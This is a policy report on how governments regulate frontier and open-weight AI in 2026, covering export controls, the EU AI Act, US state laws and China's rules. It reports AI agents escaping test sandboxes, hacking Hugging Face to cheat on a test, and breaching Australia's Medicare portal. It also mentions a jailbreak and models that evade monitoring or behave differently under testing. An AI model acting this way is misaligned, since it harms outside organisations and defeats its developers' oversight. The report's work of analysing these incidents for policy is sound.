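Delaying an open release can be worthwhile even if the delay is too short for defenders to finish preparing. Suppose forecasters warn of a new ability three months before a frontier model reaches it, an open model matches it five months after that, and defences take a year to build. If work on the defences starts at the warning, society is exposed for four months. Delaying the open release by two months would cut this to two.

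### How much the buffer achieves

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 is the best test so far. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and warned that such abilities would soon spread. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3, whose weights were public by about September, the first open model to reach Mythos Preview's level. Epoch AI scored it 160 on its cyber index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. AISI's tests suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro had clearly caught up by November. Open models therefore took between five and seven months to catch up.

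Some defenders used the time well, including the Linux developers who fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

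The buffer therefore helps a browser maker, which can update its users' software within days, much more than it helps a hospital or water company whose equipment is hard to replace. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

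Lambert is less worried. In early October he wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk. A wave of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then came to light. At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he said he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might understate the disruption ahead.

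Lambert seems right that open models have not caused a catastrophe so far, but this is weak evidence about other dangers. Companies can repair software after an attack and learn from it, whereas a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine.

### Before release

The law has the most power before a developer publishes a model's weights. It could require the developer to test the model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards. If the results were bad, the developer could delay the release, publish a weaker version or keep the weights private.

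Developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights, which gives officials a chance to test it. In July, after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 as a paid service but before the planned release of its weights, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. But if the result had been alarming, neither UK AISI nor CAISI could have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights.

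A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI still found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model from June. Moonshot's changes may have weakened the model, but they did not keep it far from the frontier. A regulator would therefore need to test the finished model, not only read a description of its training.

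For most of the leading open models, only China's government could impose such rules. In July, Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but also for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### After release

Once a model's weights are public, governments can still regulate the companies that run it for others. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from hosting companies. The law could require these companies to monitor their customers and block misuse, much as the developer of a closed model can.

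This works only while running the model requires a hosting company. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. The developer of a new frontier ability may therefore control it for about half a year, and hosting companies may partly control it for another few months. After that, anyone with a good gaming computer may be able to run a model that has it.

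Hosts also compete on price. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though Opus got further. If strict rules made the reputable hosts more expensive or less convenient, some customers would move to hosts in other countries.

Chip controls can affect only the training of future models, and they do little to prevent the training of models the size of recent open ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Koonin's example of an untraceable training run. Fewer than 2,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days, and China has hundreds of times that many smuggled chips. Controls may do more to slow future open models if those models need much larger clusters.

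Finally, the law can hold businesses responsible for what they do with an open model. A bank that uses Kimi to assess loan applications has to obey the same lending laws as one that uses Claude, and officials can easily find the bank. These laws can reduce accidents and discrimination, but they do not affect criminals who run the model at home.

### What export controls can reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

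A government can restrict access to a model while a company still holds the weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A similar order could not have switched off GLM-5.3, which was running on computers around the world.

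An earlier American rule reflected this limit by exempting published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send them to countries such as China and Russia at all. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption automatically covered every open-weight model and made the controls largely symbolic. The criticism is fair for open models. The rule could still have protected leading companies' private weights, but the Trump administration dropped it within months.

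Governments can also put pressure on the developer. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using deceptive queries to copy abilities from an American model and of training on restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and "Entity List designations" were options, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). American firms often need a licence to supply goods, software or technology to a company on that list.

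A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but it would not remove any copies of Kimi K3. If Chinese developers depend on the alleged copying from American models, American companies can also slow them down by detecting and blocking the accounts they use. Blocking accounts would help less against a developer that can make the same progress on its own.

### Open models under the EU's AI Act

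Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of open models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

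The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which normally means those above the Act's compute threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack, even if they intend to publish the weights.

This concentrates the strict duties on the models most likely to be dangerous, but the compute threshold identifies those models poorly. Training Kimi K2.5 took less than 60% of the compute needed to reach the threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. It scored 148 on the general index, slightly below GPT-5's 150, although GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train. Other leading open models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, used even less than Kimi K2.5. The Commission could still designate these models individually, but it would have to make the case for each one.

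Enforcement is also harder after release. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and could probably get large European websites to take it down, but people would keep the copies they already had. The Act's duties for developers also don't reach most people who alter a model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on these duties only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and weakening a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

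### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where people need the government's permission to publish.

The main precedent comes from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission. As Lawfare recounts, a federal court held that both the paper and the source code were speech. Programmers write source code in a language that other people can read, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, because they are billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted automatically.

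Legal scholars disagree about how much this difference matters. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet it still describes a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

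Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the speech objections to California's SB 1047 "quite weak". Its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, which makes their agreement on the legal point more persuasive. But SB 1047 would have made open release riskier for developers of the largest models without banning it, so their conclusion may not extend to a licensing requirement.

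*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must decide quickly and must prove that the film is unprotected, and that a judge must be able to review the decision promptly.

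Rules like these would make a licensing requirement for open-weight release more likely to survive in court, but they would also make it harder to refuse a licence. An agency would have to show within a short deadline that a model was dangerous, using tests that are often inconclusive. It would probably succeed only when the evidence was strong, for example if the model had broken into well-defended networks during testing.

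### The case for leaving open models alone

Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would give up large benefits for little added safety. The Abundance Institute told the US government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that open models increase competition and offer nonprofit organisations like itself advantages over closed ones. AISI, whose job is to look for dangers, also says the benefits are real. Users can run an open model without sending their data to another company, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study its weights directly, as some AISI staff do.

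These benefits are a good argument against rules for all open models, but a weaker one against a rule limited to extreme abilities. Most businesses and researchers do not need a model that can help make a biological weapon. Hacking is a harder case because the skills involved overlap with ordinary programming, so a rule that kept the best hacking models private could also keep the best programming models private.

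Openness can also help defenders. A small software company can use an open model to check its own code cheaply and privately, which is why Lambert sees open models as providing balance. But attackers get the same tool on the same day, and they only need to find one flaw that the defenders have missed. Giving defenders a new ability before attackers get it would provide most of this benefit without that disadvantage, provided that small organisations are included as well as the largest technology companies.

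A further objection is that restrictions would be too burdensome and still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the material they restricted was scarce. An article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would force developers to check every customer, which would destroy open access without stopping domestic misuse. Both objections are strong against permanently restricting an ability but weaker against delaying an unusually dangerous model's release by a few months, because there are no public copies to control until the developer publishes the weights.

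A delay in one country achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Hedlin therefore wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. The US framework for reviewing models before release already exempts domestic open models. Better American models might well attract ordinary businesses and so reduce accidents, but people who intend harm would still choose whichever model helped them most.

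Some people who fear AI would leave open models alone for a different reason. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger is that frontier models will help build ever more powerful successors until nobody can control them. Current open models are not capable enough to do this, so danielms would stop frontier development and does not think that requires banning open weights. The author works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in the question. But stopping frontier development would affect open models too, because their developers would have no new frontier abilities to copy.

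## What have the AI laws now in force achieved?

The European Union, China and three American states have laws that bind frontier developers. Officials there now receive information that companies used to keep private, and some companies have changed what they publish. Nobody has shown that any of these laws prevented a serious incident, but the American laws are new and the EU could not fine developers until August 2026.

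### What the EU requires

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for developers of models that pose a systemic risk. They must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The harms include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

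These duties began in August 2025. Models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains. Few frontier models stay in service that long, so the delay matters little for them.

The Act gives few details about how to assess or reduce risks. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing risks, to send officials a report on each new model, and in most cases to bring in outside evaluators. It also agrees to make a first incident report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

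Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach". No Chinese developer had signed when TechInformed reviewed the list.

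A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing mainly reduces paperwork and gives a company more certainty about what officials will accept. The code has the least influence on the Chinese developers that make most of the leading open-weight models, and officials have to check separately whether each of them is complying with the Act.

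### The first four months of enforcement

During the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone. Its AI Office, which oversees these models, held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it pressed developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks.

The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer a request for information, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings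 Implementing Act*, it covers how developers must give officials access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings before any fine.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. In late August it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later confirmed that Chinese developers had also received them, Dunya News reported in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

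The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Virkkunen described the requests in two October speeches quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," she said in Dublin on October 14.

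By then the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and made formal demands. In November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

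On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

This improves on voluntary disclosure because officials can ask again when a company's first answer is inadequate, and can punish a company that doesn't reply. But outsiders cannot see the replies, and officials have limited means of checking them. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

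The process has also been slow compared with the pace of the industry, though not for the Commission, whose competition cases often take years. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so an investigation opened in December or January would begin five or six months later. Anthropic alone has released at least two new frontier models since September.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

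That is roughly one person for every company that received a request in August. The office would need about 60 people to supervise just the three leading developers as closely as American officials supervise the largest banks.

The New York Times concluded in September, after more than 20 interviews, that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Act had become a cautionary tale. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk (2026) summarises both criticisms in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Virkkunen denies that the rules are already out of date, pointing out that they require developers to keep assessing and monitoring their models as the technology changes. In principle, that requirement is a good answer to the pacing problem, but AI Office staff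 still have to read the assessments and notice what is wrong with them.

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts gives the office some help. It needs only a simple majority to send an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Its members warned that developers' security was inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported.

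### Does the Act cover an agent that escapes from a test?

The outcome of the investigations may depend on a legal question that legislators did not foresee. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, broke out of a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's working systems to cheat on the test. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

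The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as the first test of the limits of that exemption.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to call an escape "putting an agent into service". A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing itself, but that the rules apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging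 Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this seems to give the Commission only weak support, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. Article 55 supports the Commission more strongly. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, and the mention of development would have little effect if development were wholly exempt.

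Scannell's side can answer that Article 55 still concerns models that a company sells in Europe, and a model under test may never be sold. The Commission may therefore have a stronger case if it argues that the companies assessed their risks badly, rather than that the attacks themselves broke the law. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

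Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation would cover only escapes that affect Europe. Hugging Face has European customers, but officials had to ask Anthropic whether any of the organisations its model attacked were based in the EU. If the Commission loses, it will have little authority over what a developer does with a model before release, including internal use.

### California, New York and Illinois

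California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model above the state's compute threshold. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it with a summary of their risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

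The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also lists some of the ways this could happen, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a phrase that The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quoted with some amusement before the summer of 2026.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The EU may not be able to require this, because its research exemption could cover that stage of development.

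New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and Michigan and Massachusetts have comparable bills. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among states on published safety frameworks.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
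|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines in the American laws are tiny compared with the industry's budgets. Anthropic spends $1 million on computing power about every 13 minutes, at the rate You estimates for the third quarter of 2026. An American fine would hurt a company mainly through the publicity. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, and a company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

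California's legislators left much of what had made SB 1047 controversial out of SB 53. The law has no annual outside audits, no 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and no duty to be able to shut a model down completely, according to ZwillGen. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general update the rules. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains. Each update is therefore subject to the slow lawmaking behind the pacing problem.

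The law's most serious gap is in checking whether companies tell the truth. ARI points out that it provides no systematic way to do this, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and suspicion. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about the law, but they say California must still decide which companies it should cover and how to sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. The state will also have to prepare for the possibility that AI automates AI research entirely. A framework that its developer revises once a year may not keep up with that change.

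*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, compares all three laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that outsiders can check and enforce.

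### The first alleged breach

One dispute has already tested this in practice. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without special safeguards in case it deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. OpenAI's published framework appeared to require those safeguards at that risk level.

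OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The company said it was confident that it had obeyed the law. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published its framework and the law had made it binding. Before 2026, breaking such a promise would have embarrassed the company but not exposed it to a fine. But OpenAI wrote the promise and was the first to interpret it. A company that fears such a dispute can rewrite its framework in vaguer terms, though California requires it to publish and justify major changes within 30 days, so the public would see them.

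Nobody will know how a court would interpret such a document unless the attorney general brings a case. If he never does, other developers may conclude that they can safely resolve every ambiguity in their own favour.

### Registration in China

China has controlled AI services before release for longer than any other country. Since August 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

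The technical standard for the assessment, first issued in 2024, is unusually specific. The company must test its model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

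By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. Officials also punish companies after they release a product. The regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of them unregistered, in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025.

China's rules have changed the behaviour of models more plainly than any Western law has. Chinese chatbots avoid or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and developers train them to do so because they could not otherwise offer them to the public. This is strong evidence that a government can make developers submit models for approval before release, and that developers will follow the rules.

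It is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot tells people, and they include political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Officials can check for these with a list of questions, and a few bad answers do limited damage. Such a list would not reveal whether an agent will break out of a test environment or whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

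The Chinese rules also have a gap much like Europe's, because they exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. And they apply to services, so a developer that publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download is not obviously covered.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia suggests how well the reporting rules would work when a frontier model harms someone abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

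A delay of about three months is far longer than any deadline in the table, but this does not show that any of these laws would have produced an earlier warning.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach of a health database with minor effects would probably not qualify, even though OpenAI is based in the state. New York's shorter deadline helps only if an incident meets the law's definition.

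The EU's code of practice is broader and would give a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That report would go to officials in Europe, who have no clear duty to tell Australia. It might not reach them if the agent was still being tested or if the breach had no effect in the EU.

Ordinary privacy law did not fill the gap either. Australia, like many countries, requires the organisation that holds personal data to report a breach. Here that organisation was the victim, and it did not know about the breach. The developer had records that could show what its agent had done. A better rule would require the developer to notify the owner of any system its model enters without permission, and the government of the country concerned, whether or not anyone was hurt.

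Even that rule would depend on the developer noticing the incident, because reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers one. A company that rarely examines its agents' records will seldom have to report anything. Regulators could require developers to search those records regularly, just as banks must watch for suspicious payments.

The Hugging Face case went better. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI notified the EU of that breach under the AI Act. It did so within weeks of the Commission gaining the power to fine companies that fail to report. OpenAI might have told the EU even without the law, since it also announced the breach publicly.

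### Do developers keep their promises?

The American state laws and the EU's code both rely heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves, so their effect depends largely on how much those frameworks contain and whether developers follow them. Most research on this covers the period before the laws took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have had defences it did not disclose. A regulator with access to confidential information could check whether it did.

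Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the content of 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have scored only 52%. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully, satisfy California's law and still do far less than a nuclear operator or an airline must.

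AI developers seem to have become less open overall just before the laws took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, fell from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that drop reflects harder criteria in the 2025 edition.

These scores are a baseline. If researchers repeat the exercises in 2027 with the same criteria, the results will show whether companies covered by the new laws have improved more than others. For now, one case suggests what legal requirements might add. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. It faced no penalty, whereas a large developer in California that had no framework today could be fined.

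### Incidents since the laws took effect

The most alarming incidents on record happened while these laws were in force. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face almost a year after the EU's duties began and about six months after California's. Both laws have already failed if they are judged by whether they prevent such incidents.

It is harder to judge whether the laws have reduced the risk, because nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without them. Models also became much more capable during the same months, which would have led to more incidents under any law. And a good reporting rule increases the number of recorded incidents at first, because officials learn of ones that companies would previously have kept secret.

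Other laws have been used at least as actively. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the claim completely without merit. Bot Mutiny lists both cases. Neither depends on a definition of a frontier model or on an exemption for research. If the lawsuit succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to contain their tests better, whatever the European Commission decides.

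Better evidence should be available from 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an annual summary of the incidents that developers report, with the companies' names removed. If the summary included serious incidents that nobody outside the companies had known about, the law would have brought them to light. If it were nearly empty, after a year in which agents broke into a model-hosting company and a national health system, the legislature would have good reason to widen the definition of an incident.

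## What happened when the US government stepped into model releases?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models comparable to California's or the EU's, but in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced two of the world's most capable models off the market and delayed the general release of another. It used a law written for other purposes and requests that companies were formally free to refuse. These actions are the most direct test so far of whether a government can control the release of a frontier model.

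### A voluntary review

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI developers alone. It changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", and a draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. The final order cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

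President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before any other outsider received it. It could also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access, so that these partners could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

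The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* recounts that the White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. But the disclaimer meant only that its section of the order created no new licensing power. Another clause preserved the powers that agencies already had, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

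### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

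Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The administration's explanation came out later. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that the administration believed Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

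Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account, describing the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process for doing so.

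Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. At a House hearing in July, he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing that evaluation.

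On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, but neither side has made clear what it did about the jailbreak.

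### How an online service became an export

The Commerce Department can require a single company to get an export licence by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. It has often used these letters to stop chip equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The letter to Anthropic used a broad definition of "export" to cover an online service. Under a rule on "deemed exports", a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Commerce counted letting someone use a model over the internet as a release. Every foreign user in the world therefore needed a licence. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so the export control in effect banned the model within the United States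 as well.

Lawyers doubt that the law allows this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his letter also applied to Canadians.

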